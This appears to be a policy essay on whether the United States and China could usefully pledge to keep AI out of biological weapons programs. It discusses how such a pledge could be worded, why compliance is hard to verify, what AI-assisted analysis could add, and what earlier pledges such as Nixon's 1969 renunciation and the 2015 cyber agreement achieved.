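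Earlier arms control shows that a government can sign an agreement with a country it still accuses of violating another one. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC in 1984 and signed a treaty with it on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987. But that treaty included inspections, so the United States relied less on trust, and a promise without inspections needs more careful wording.

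| Possible wording | What it implies about the other government | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither country uses AI in a biological weapons program." | Each government confirms the other's present conduct. | Neither can know this, and both have expressed doubts about the other. |
| "Both countries comply fully with the BWC." | Each government vouches for the other's whole record. | Washington would contradict its own compliance reports. |
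| "Both countries recognize the need to keep AI out of biological weapons programs." | Nothing about conduct. | Recognizing a need is weaker than making a promise. |
| "The United States will not use AI in a biological weapons program", with a matching Chinese statement. | Nothing. Each government speaks only for itself. | The two texts could differ in scope or translation. |

According to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the White House said that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need" for people, not AI, to decide on any nuclear launch. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made a similar point. Neither president certified how the other's nuclear forces worked.

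The September 2026 summit produced statements that came closer to matching. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' announcements of the new dialogue. The sentences are nearly identical apart from the two names for the technology, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text put it "in November". Small differences in wording hardly matter for a meeting date, but they could matter a great deal if one government promised to avoid "research" and the other only "development".

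An unwritten understanding is riskier than a written one because the two sides' accounts of it may not match. Bessent described such an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting, but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua passage that reports only Xi's general proposal to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions.

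Matching written promises about future conduct are the best of these options, if negotiators agree on the wording of the promise in both languages. Each government could add that its statement is not a judgment of the other's past or present compliance. The State Department could then publish its next findings on China without contradicting the president, and Beijing could keep asking about American laboratories.

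A promise about the future might still look like an admission that the government did such work before. The wording "will continue not to" would avoid that impression, but it would also let the other side dispute the claim about the past. The BWC offers a simpler model. In Article I, each member undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop these weapons, and a country does not admit to having had them by joining.

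## Why compliance cannot be verified and what AI could add

Matching promises would let each government make its own statement, but each would still want to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Verification means procedures that let others check this with a stated level of confidence. Inspectors do this for nuclear material and chemical weapons. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible in biology.

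### What an inspector would and would not see

A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much the same machinery as one that grows them for weapons, so finding the machinery doesn't show which purpose it serves. The machinery is also common. NTI points out that bioscience is used throughout the economy, so an inspectorate would have to consider drug companies, universities and hospitals as well as army laboratories. Lewis writes in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that remote verification is difficult without the consent of the state concerned.

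A weapons program can also be small. The Pentagon explored this in Project Bacchus, which The New York Times revealed in September 2001. A team bought equipment on the open market and built a working germ plant in Nevada, where it produced only harmless bacteria. IDSA (2024), a defense research institute in New Delhi, notes in comparing the BWC with other treaties that counting materials doesn't help much either. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but living agents multiply, so a correct count of vials today is a poor guide to how much material a laboratory could have next month.

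A government doesn't need a stockpile until it expects to use one. Before then, it may have little more than samples, trained staff and a lawful factory. Inspectors who came at that stage might find no weapons, even if the development work had already violated Article I.

The difference between a lawful project and an unlawful one may be an order, a budget line or a conversation, and leaders can keep records of these far from the laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that staff can clean a laboratory quickly and that many sites hold trade secrets. Governments therefore resist visits that might not reveal much anyway.

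### When design moves to computers

AI moves some of the early work out of the laboratory. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), a brief by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, describes tools that can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. In the experiment that prompted Lewis's essay, researchers trained models on millions of natural genomes and had them design whole viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in laboratory tests, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Biothreats & Biosecurity*.

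An inspector who visited that laboratory would have seen people testing viruses, which is routine work for many virologists. The design work could have happened in an ordinary office or a rented data center, and neither would appear on a list of biological facilities. To check it, inspectors would have to read the files of biodefense laboratories and drug companies, which governments are especially reluctant to show foreigners. A government could also delete those files much more easily than it could dismantle a factory.

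Digital laboratory records also provide new evidence. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), notes that laboratories have moved from paper notebooks to digital systems that record who entered, what the equipment did and what the environmental sensors measured. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot anomalies in such data.

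This is useful to a national regulator supervising a private laboratory but much less useful against a state program, because the state under suspicion would control the records. Smith and colleagues also discuss distributed ledgers, shared record systems that make later tampering evident. But a ledger could not show that the original entries were true.

### An illustration with 1,000 facilities

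Because illicit sites are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate inspection method would be false. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how accurate biological inspections would be.

Suppose one of a country's 1,000 dual-use facilities is illicit, and inspectors flag an illicit site 95% of the time and wrongly flag a lawful site 5% of the time. They would flag about 50 of the 999 lawful sites and probably the illicit one. A flagged site would have only about a 2% chance of being illicit (0.95 divided by 50.9).

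| Inspection plan | Lawful sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the illicit one | Chance that inspectors catch the illicit site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect all 1,000 sites once | About 50 | 2% | 95% |
| Inspect the flagged sites a second time | 2 or 3 | 27% | 90% |
| Inspect the remaining flagged sites a third time | About 0.1 | 87% | 86% |
| Inspect 20 sites that intelligence has singled out, if the illicit one is among them | About 1 | 50% | 95% |

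The calculation makes repeated inspection look effective only because it treats each visit as an independent test, which real visits would not be. A military vaccine plant whose size and guards worry one team will worry the next team too, and a good cover story may work more than once. A second visit helps most when inspectors look at something new, such as purchase records. Each extra round also gives the illicit site another chance to pass.

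Using intelligence to target inspections can make them more likely to reach an illicit site. If intelligence narrows the search to 20 sites and the illicit one is among them, the chance that a single round of inspections reaches it rises from 2% to 50%. If the intelligence is wrong, inspectors will miss the program however carefully they search those 20 sites.

UN inspectors in Iraq had some success in 1995 by comparing import records with medical needs. They found that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. That July, Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and it disclosed more after a senior official defected in August. However, the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a country that had just lost a war, and neither the United States nor China would accept anything similar.

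In this example, inspectors would flag about 50 sites in each country even if neither had any illicit ones. Politicians would probably use such a list to support accusations like those made about Fort Detrick and China's military medical institutions. A clean result would be more informative, since a site that passed would have roughly a 1 in 19,000 chance of being illicit, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the visit.

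### VEREX and the protocol of 2001

In 1991, BWC members at the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, nicknamed VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. By September 1993, the group had assessed 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications, required no visit, while others involved on-site interviews, sampling and inspections.

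VEREX concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance by making states' activities more transparent. It did not find that the treaty was verifiable, but its conclusion encouraged members to begin negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would declare relevant facilities and accept some visits to them, and a new organization could investigate suspected violations.

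On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes to its approach would make it acceptable. He argued that its measures would not improve the ability of the United States to verify compliance, would do little to deter a cheater, and would put biodefense work and commercial secrets at risk. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment. Wasil and colleagues mention only the concern about proprietary information, but Mahley's argument that the measures would be ineffective was at least as important to the American case.

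European allies and many arms control specialists thought the rejection was a mistake. They replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to guarantee catching it. Some pointed out that American negotiators, under pressure from a drug industry that opposed routine visits, had helped to weaken the inspection measures that Washington then called too weak. Britain and other countries had run trial visits at working plants and reported that "managed access", in which a site limits inspectors' view of sensitive areas, could protect commercial secrets.

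Both sides were partly right. The base-rate arithmetic supports the American doubt that routine visits would expose a hidden program, but it doesn't show that visits are useless. The United States also did not offer a stronger system in place of the draft. Bacchus further complicates the American position. It was a defensive exercise, but a foreign inspector who found its secret germ plant in the Nevada desert would have had good reason to suspect otherwise.

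China also objected to parts of the 2001 text. Because the United States rejected it, other governments with doubts never had to decide whether to accept the final version, and Beijing has since been able to call for verification without facing a specific inspection plan.

Later American administrations were more conciliatory but did not return to the protocol. Sullivan (2021), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, urged members to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" and look for new ways to increase transparency and strengthen compliance.

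### Trump's proposal for AI verification

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump promised an American-led campaign to make countries obey the BWC. It would rely on a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), a skeptical account by a blogger who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. The White House published no plan, and Trump did not say what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

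Russia praised the proposal, but in December it blocked the agenda of the treaty members' annual meeting, which then lasted only one day.

China's response was more reserved. The day after Trump's speech, AFP asked the foreign ministry about the speech, including his remarks on Russian oil. Spokesman Guo Jiakun defended China's trade with Russia and the role of the UN, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025* (2025). He did not mention biological weapons, though the reporter had not asked about them.

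A month later, Ambassador Shen Jian had a better opportunity to respond, in a UN debate on biological and chemical weapons. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, repeated China's support for a verification mechanism and said that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides". He did not mention the American plan, although he discussed AI in connection with chemical weapons, including a workshop that China had held with the chemical weapons inspectorate. Beijing neither accepted nor rejected Trump's idea, and it had no concrete proposal to judge.

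The United States could have supplied one in Geneva that December, but it submitted no working paper and instead held a lunchtime event on the 15th. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed the question "What exactly is AI?" and advertised a discussion of how AI could contribute to "implementation, verification, and enforcement".

Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and trace the source of an attack. He also mentioned better screening of DNA orders. According to The Trench, he brought up verification again in his final paragraph but did not connect it with AI there. The speakers also avoided questions about how to prove that such a system worked.

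Most of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, but few would help one government verify another's compliance. DNA screening, for example, may stop a private customer from ordering dangerous material, but a state with its own synthesis equipment would not need to order it.

The proposal had apparently produced little by August 2026. No known American document explained how the system would work, and neither government was known to have tested one. That month, the US delegation in Geneva was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in a passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

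Staffing may be part of the explanation. About 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Biden's term, according to *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report. By August 2026, the White House relied on a small group that included a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. A team of that size would struggle to design an international verification system.

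### What AI could add

Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel says none expects it to solve the verification problem alone. The more modest proposals would use AI on information that governments already publish or exchange.

The most practical use of AI would be to translate the yearly confidence-building reports, compare them across years and point out omissions. Georgetown Security Studies Review also suggests combining them with budgets, patents, procurement notices and scientific papers. A sudden purchase of specialized equipment or an abrupt fall in a laboratory's publications might deserve a question. A human analyst would examine each lead, and governments could then seek an explanation under Article V.

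In the early 1990s, VEREX considered monitoring publications, but doing it thoroughly in many languages would have required a large staff. AI makes the same method much cheaper. But Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that nobody had yet used AI tools to support BWC reporting, and described proposals for AI detection and verification as "largely untested".

In the dispute over Chinese toxin research, an AI tool could search Chinese journals for work on marine toxins and compare the results with China's yearly reports. Other BWC members could then check part of the American finding for themselves, which they cannot easily do now. But the comparison would not show whether the scientists wanted an antidote or a weapon, which is what the two governments disagree about.

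The available data are also uneven. Of the 113 members that filed reports in the year covered by the treaty support unit's 2025 annual report, 39 made them public and 74 restricted access. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that a system using only public information would scrutinize open countries most closely and could miss secretive ones. Other members can read the restricted reports, so a system that members ran together could include them, but members would first have to agree on who controlled it. China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust a system that ran on servers owned by a company from the other country.

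A government could also mislead the system by planting false papers or procurement notices. Or it could stop publishing sensitive work, although a sudden silence might attract attention.

False alarms would remain a problem at this scale. Software that scanned a million papers and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would give analysts a thousand false leads. AI could help rank the flagged papers, but investigating them would still take people with scientific training and, in many cases, cooperation from the country concerned.

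### Why partial transparency is still worth having

If the only acceptable standard is near-certain detection, the BWC will probably never have verification. NTI argues for a lower standard. Its proposals include better confidence-building reports and an international assessment process modeled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts and a host government review the country's readiness for health emergencies. NTI is also planning a pilot to test whether AI can find meaningful signs of weapons-related work. NTI sees transparency as a way to build trust and reduce the risk of an arms race.

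If lawful laboratories in the earlier illustration explained their work better, and inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, the number of lawful sites flagged would fall from 50 to about 10. The chance that a flagged site was the illicit one would rise from about 2% to 9%. A flag would still not prove a violation, but officials could investigate 10 or 11 sites much more thoroughly than 51.

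Transparency can also make concealment harder. A government that publishes its laboratories' budgets, staff and research has to keep any false account consistent for years, and each detail gives foreign analysts something to check against other evidence. AI would make these checks faster, though it could also help the government keep a false account consistent.

States can show visitors their facilities without a treaty. The Simons Center's *Partnerships essential to bio threat prevention* describes a 2012 tour of US biodefense facilities for foreign ambassadors, along with an American initiative on biological transparency. Like the 2018 visit to the Lugar Center in Georgia, the tour took place on the host's terms and was poor evidence about anything hidden. It could still correct simple misunderstandings about what a building was for and who worked there.

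Critics worry that partial measures give false reassurance. A state with a secret program could host tours, file detailed reports and then cite its openness whenever anyone complained. This danger is greatest when governments present transparency as proof of compliance. Honest states also bear most of the burden, because the information they release can help foreign intelligence services or commercial competitors.

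Money limits what the treaty's own institutions can do. IDSA puts the BWC's 2023 budget at $2.1 million, which had to cover meetings and a four-person support unit. A routine inspection system may be technically possible, but members would have to decide how much to pay for a modest gain in confidence. AI analysis of existing reports would cost far less, so it makes sense to try it first.

The United States and China could begin without waiting for the other members. Each could use the existing yearly form on biodefense programs to explain how its military laboratories use AI, and neither would need the other's permission. Outsiders could not confirm that a country's account was complete, but if a laboratory later published work inconsistent with it, they could ask about the specific discrepancy.

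## What an unverified pledge can change

A government with a secret biological weapons program would promise that it has none as readily as an honest government would, so readers of a joint statement on AI could not learn from the signatures whether either country has such a program. From a study of five security agreements, Wasil and colleagues similarly conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, top American officials questioned whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

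This argument is correct when a government loses nothing by signing. A pledge can still matter if governments stand to lose something by lying, or if the pledge changes what people inside those governments do. Five earlier promises, three of them about biological weapons, give some idea of when that happens.

### What the other side learns from a signature

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival government has a secret program. If honest governments and violators all sign the pledge, the official's estimate should still be 50% after the rival signs.

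Now suppose only 60% of violators sign, because the rest fear exposure. Out of 100 governments, 50 honest ones and 30 violators would sign. Violators would make up 30 of the 80 signatories, so the official's estimate should fall to 37.5%.

The figures are invented, but the official's conclusion depends heavily on who would refuse:

| Honest governments that sign | Violators that sign | Chance that a signatory is a violator | Chance that a government that refuses is a violator |
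|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Nobody refuses |
| 100% | 60% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% | 56% | 0% |

In the last row, the signature makes the official slightly more suspicious. That could happen if careful lawyers kept some honest governments from signing a vaguely worded pledge, while violators signed regardless of the wording.

A pledge therefore informs the other side only if signing is riskier for a violator than for an honest government. Long negotiations and awkward summits don't help, because both kinds of government go through them. A new promise on AI is also less informative because the United States and China have already joined the BWC, and their presidents issued a joint text on it in 1998. A government willing to break a treaty would hardly be afraid to sign a weaker statement, so 60% is probably too optimistic for an unverified pledge.

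### Orders and laws inside a government

A president who makes a promise normally has to tell officials what it requires. Those officials can then close a project or refuse to fund a new one, and a scientist who receives a suspicious assignment can point to the president's words. A pledge can therefore restrain people who work for a leader who means it, such as the staff of an army institute who might otherwise begin weapons work on their own initiative. It does not stop a leader who secretly orders what the pledge forbids.

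President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the best example of what an unverified pledge can change. On 25 November 1969, he announced that the United States would end its offensive program and do only defensive research. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, calls the announcement highly unusual and unanticipated. Nixon asked no other country for a matching promise and accepted no inspections, yet the army destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities within a few years.

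Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons was easy to keep because the US government had already lost interest in them. An internal review had found that they had little military value for a country with nuclear arms, so few officials fought to save them. Nixon was mostly announcing a decision that had already been made. Announcing it publicly may have made it harder to reverse, since any later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to repudiate the promise or hide the work.

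The CIA also failed to comply. Its staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which the public learned about only in 1975, during a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. The quantity was tiny compared with the army's former stocks, but a president can evidently give a clear order and still not know whether every agency has carried it out. The same would be true of an order about AI, and a computer file would be easier to overlook than a container of toxin.

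A domestic law can bind officials more firmly than a speech. It can make weapons work a crime, protect employees who report it and remain in force after the president leaves office. A pledge has none of these effects, although a government can use one to argue for new legislation. But the government under suspicion is also the one that enforces the law. In April 1992, Yeltsin issued a decree banning work that breached the BWC, but he could not, or would not, make his generals open their laboratories.

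### Defectors and leaks

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the BWC in 1972. It risked little by signing. CISSM notes that Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union left both provisions out of the final text they negotiated.

The Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 but reserved the right to retaliate with biological weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Since the protocol banned only the use of these weapons, the Soviet Union went on developing them. The BWC later banned development too, but the Soviet program continued.

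The most obvious risk for a violator is exposure. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and persuaded some Western scientists.

Defectors did more to discredit the Soviet account. Slides by Milton Leitenberg, published by CISSM (2019), list the two most important. The first defected in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years. He directed one of the four major research institutes of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that did much of the biological weapons work. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, followed in the fall of 1992.

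Even senior scientists knew only part of the program. A small group in the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side, and a separate commission oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made decisions. They could tell Western officials about laboratories and production lines, but much less about whether or when Soviet leaders meant to use the weapons.

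The treaty made the first defector's account more useful. The Soviet Union had promised not to develop biological weapons, so Britain and the United States could confront Mikhail Gorbachev with a violation, as they did in 1990. Without the treaty, the program would have been alarming but lawful. The ban may not have encouraged either defector to leave, since Soviet citizens had many other reasons to do so.

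A leak is even more valuable when inspectors can follow it up. In 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected the country and found it in breach of its obligations. The BWC has no such agency, so Britain and the United States had to negotiate access to Soviet laboratories themselves.

A joint promise on AI would have the same problem on a smaller scale. It would give a Chinese or American scientist a clear reason to object to weapons work, and the other government a text to cite if the scientist revealed that work. Both effects would matter less if AI reduced the number of scientists involved.

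### The joint statement of September 1992

The negotiations over access produced the closest precedent for a joint statement on state biological weapons programs. In September 1992, after talks in Moscow, the American, British and Russian governments announced that Russia had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30%. All three confirmed their commitment to the BWC.

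The statement did much more than make a pledge. It allowed Britain and the United States to visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, provided they protected commercial secrets, and Russia could later make similar visits to their sites. Working groups would discuss visits to military sites.

British and American teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. The governments never agreed on the terms for visiting military sites, and the process had stalled by the mid-1990s. Outsiders still have not inspected the three Russian Defense Ministry institutes at the center of the dispute.

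Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet program in 2012, call the situation since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes them as saying that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive program. Russia also went back on Yeltsin's admission. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that by the time the book appeared, Russia's policy was to deny that the Soviet Union had ever made the weapons.

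One explanation for the failure is the order of the visits. The statement guaranteed access to civilian sites, where Russia had less to hide, and left military sites for later talks. Once the civilian visits were over, Russian officers had little reason to agree to anything more. Because the visits went both ways, Russia could also raise suspicions about Western drug companies.

Politics may explain the outcome as much as the drafting does. A better text would not have changed Yeltsin's dependence on his army, which he may not have controlled well enough to open its laboratories. It also would not have changed Washington's need for his help securing Soviet nuclear weapons, which probably seemed more urgent.

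Foreign scientists gained access to many former Biopreparat institutes later in the 1990s, mainly because the United States paid for joint research through its threat reduction programs. The institutes needed the money. The Defense Ministry's laboratories had their own budget and remained closed, which suggests that the grants did more than the joint statement to get foreign scientists in.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

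On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. The case is unusually useful because private companies could count break-ins, which is impossible with secret biological projects.

The best figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organizations and the rest in 25 other countries and territories.

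According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, the monthly number of break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. These appear to be counts of break-ins still active in each month, since new break-ins at that rate would soon have exceeded the total of 262.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have started it. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, concluded that most of the fall came before the agreement. Dark Reading's figures are a little less clear, with the total down by about 30 by July 2015 and by about another 35 over the following ten months. FireEye found that part of the later fall came just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

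Several other things happened at about the same time. Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. FireEye and others had been publicly exposing Chinese operations since 2013. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit, American newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia of FireEye told Fortune (2016) that the causes had "all contributed to a positive result".

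American officials emphasized their own measures. In MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had run the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, answers a question about the decline by recounting the 2014 indictments. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits Xi's military reforms.

The change may also be smaller than the numbers suggest. FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and the other systems it monitored. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US China cyber espionage deal one year later* warns that Chinese hackers may simply have become harder to detect. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into American, European and Japanese companies after the agreement. A senior American official told Fortune in June 2016 that the government was not ready to say that China was fully complying.

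Even when investigators caught a hacker inside a company's network, they often could not tell whether the intrusion broke the pledge. One group prepared to remove files on navigation software from an American technology company. FireEye points out that such software can serve an army or a commercial rival, so only its eventual use would show whether taking it broke the pledge.

On a modest reading of the evidence, the promise helped sustain a decline that had other causes. The promise came after public exposure, criminal charges and a credible threat of sanctions, all of which made cheating riskier. A pledge on AI and biological weapons would have much weaker support, because AI companies cannot monitor a government that runs its own model.

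### Reputation and a standard for later complaints

Compliance with an agreement that nobody can enforce depends mostly on governments' fear for their reputations. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that if countries agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems but cannot physically stop one another, great powers will comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. He adds that a good reputation is worth more to a country that still gains from trade with the others.

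Reputation is a weak restraint on secret weapons work. A government's reputation suffers only if others discover the violation and believe the evidence, which the government can dispute for years, as Soviet officials did over Sverdlovsk. The United States and China already accuse each other of illegal or dangerous biological work, so one more accusation would harm either of them less than it would harm a country with a clean record.

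A president's personal promise might make a violation somewhat riskier. If Xi publicly gave Trump his word, proof of a violation would implicate Xi directly and could threaten trade deals he values. He would also have a reason to demand honest reports from his generals. Both effects depend on proof reaching Washington.

The 2015 promise did not stop the hacking of companies, but it had a lasting use because it let the United States and its allies complain about the same offense in the same terms. Before the promise, China had not accepted the American distinction between stealing secrets for security and stealing them for business. In November 2015, the Group of 20 leading economies endorsed a similar rule against commercial theft. In December 2018, when American officials accused Chinese hackers of a large campaign against companies, they could say that China had broken its own commitment,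 and several allies supported them.

Such a standard is less useful in biology, because the BWC already contains most of it. Russia's 2022 complaint failed to persuade the Security Council because it lacked evidence, and different treaty wording would not have helped. A joint text could be useful where the treaty is vague, for instance on research, or on what a government must do when one of its AI companies discovers that a customer is a foreign weapons program. An official raising such a case could then start with the facts, without first having to argue that the rule exists.

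### Reassurance when both sides are suspicious

So far we have assumed that the main danger is a government that wants biological weapons and lies about it. Governments can also start programs because they wrongly believe a rival has one. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose similar response confirms the first country's fears.

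Robert Jervis, who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defense and outsiders cannot tell weapons for attack from weapons for defense. Biodefense often meets the second condition, which leaves a peaceful government with no obvious way to prove that it is peaceful.

There is some evidence that this happened during the Cold War. Nixon's promise to end the American biological weapons program was true, but Moscow apparently did not believe it. According to the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that the false belief in a continuing American program may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work.

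In the late 1960s, American intelligence officers ran a secret deception campaign that falsely suggested to the Soviet Union that the United States had a hidden biological weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the American program never ended. If so, the campaign undid some of the reassurance that the president's renunciation should have provided.

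Other explanations for the Soviet buildup are at least as plausible as mistaken fear of an American threat. Ambitious scientists wanted money for modern biology and told the leadership that it had military uses. The organizations that already made the weapons wanted to grow. Officials with these interests had good reason to repeat claims about an American threat whether or not they believed them. Fear was probably one cause among several, and better reassurance might have slowed the program without ending it.

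Alibek's own story suggests that reassurance is possible, but it took a visit to change his mind. In his memoir, he wrote that he had believed the United States had a biological weapons program until December 1991, more than twenty years after Nixon's promise. That month he joined a Soviet delegation that visited four American sites and saw no sign of a program. He defected within a year.

#### Whether cheap words can reassure

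It might seem that words alone would be enough if neither government wants biological weapons for their own sake. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason for doubt in 1990. Suppose each government can abstain or arm, and values the results as follows:

- 9 if both abstain
- 8 if it arms while the other abstains
- 7 if both arm
- 0 if it abstains while the other arms.

Both governments would do best if neither armed. But a government that has decided to arm also prefers that the other abstain, because its payoff is then 8 instead of 7. It would therefore promise to abstain whether or not it planned to arm, and the other government would learn nothing from the promise.

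Each government should abstain only if it is at least 87.5% confident that the other will. At that level, abstaining and arming have the same expected value (7.875). In the earlier example, a pledge that 40% of violators were afraid to sign raised confidence in a signatory from 50% to 62.5%, which would be far below the 87.5% needed.

If being the only country without biological weapons is less disastrous, worth 6 instead of 0, the required confidence falls to 50%, and even a small gain in trust could persuade a hesitant government to abstain. The 50% figure is probably closer to the truth for two countries with nuclear weapons. Nixon gave up biological weapons without any confidence that the Soviet Union would do the same. NTI describes biological weapons as slow and unpredictable compared with other arms, which reduces the disadvantage of not having them.

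An unverified pledge can help most when neither government badly wants biological weapons, and least when one of them fears falling far behind, which AI could cause it to fear.

#### Paxton's argument about AI

Paxton described a security dilemma of this kind in September 2026, when he worried that rivalry over AI could make Beijing more suspicious of American intentions in biology. He added that leading American figures put the chance of advanced AI ending humanity at 10–25%. China could see exclusion from such a powerful technology as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington offers. He thought the suspicion was most likely to spread to biology if the United States pursued superiority without adequate safeguards.

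A joint promise could interrupt that reasoning, because each side's military planners would know that the rival's leader had specifically ruled out the use they feared. Officials who oppose a biological program could also cite the promise in internal debates.

There is some evidence of the general suspicion that Paxton describes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published by War on the Rocks, that China suspects American talk of AI safety is a way to keep China in second place. But that suspicion is about economic and technological power, and a pledge on biological weapons would barely affect it. China's complaints about American laboratories concern real buildings and military contracts, so explaining what happens in those buildings would probably reassure Beijing more than a pledge about AI.

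### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders jointly stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the only joint statement by the two countries' leaders on a military danger of AI that has a published text. China had not taken that position before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement did not provide for inspections or define human control.

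Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describes the negotiations in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). They lasted more than a year, although hardly anyone wanted to let a machine decide. Chinese officials were generally skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

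Sullivan thinks the statement is significant because it showed that the two countries can manage risks together while they compete. He helped secure it, so he has an interest in its being seen as significant. No public evidence shows that either country changed how it runs its nuclear forces. American policy already required a human decision, and China had never announced a plan to do without one.

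The year of bargaining may suggest that Beijing took the words seriously, since a government has little reason to argue for long over a text it intends to ignore. Beijing may also have been slow because it wanted something in return, or because its diplomats distrust any American draft. The presidents met in Lima two months before Biden left office, and Xi said there that he was ready to work with the incoming Trump administration. He may have agreed to the statement then because it was a harmless way to show this.

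China accepted some friction with Russia, but it would have faced that friction whether or not it meant to keep the promise. By the same reasoning as in the signing example, the United States learned that China valued an agreement but learned very little about Chinese nuclear plans.

A biological pledge would probably be harder to negotiate. Because China has supported Russia's accusations, a text signed without Moscow could expose a wider difference between Beijing and Moscow than the nuclear sentence did. If Russia joined, as Lewis suggested, Beijing would avoid that problem, but Washington would be exchanging promises with a government it already accuses of breaking the same promise.

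### How an empty pledge could do harm

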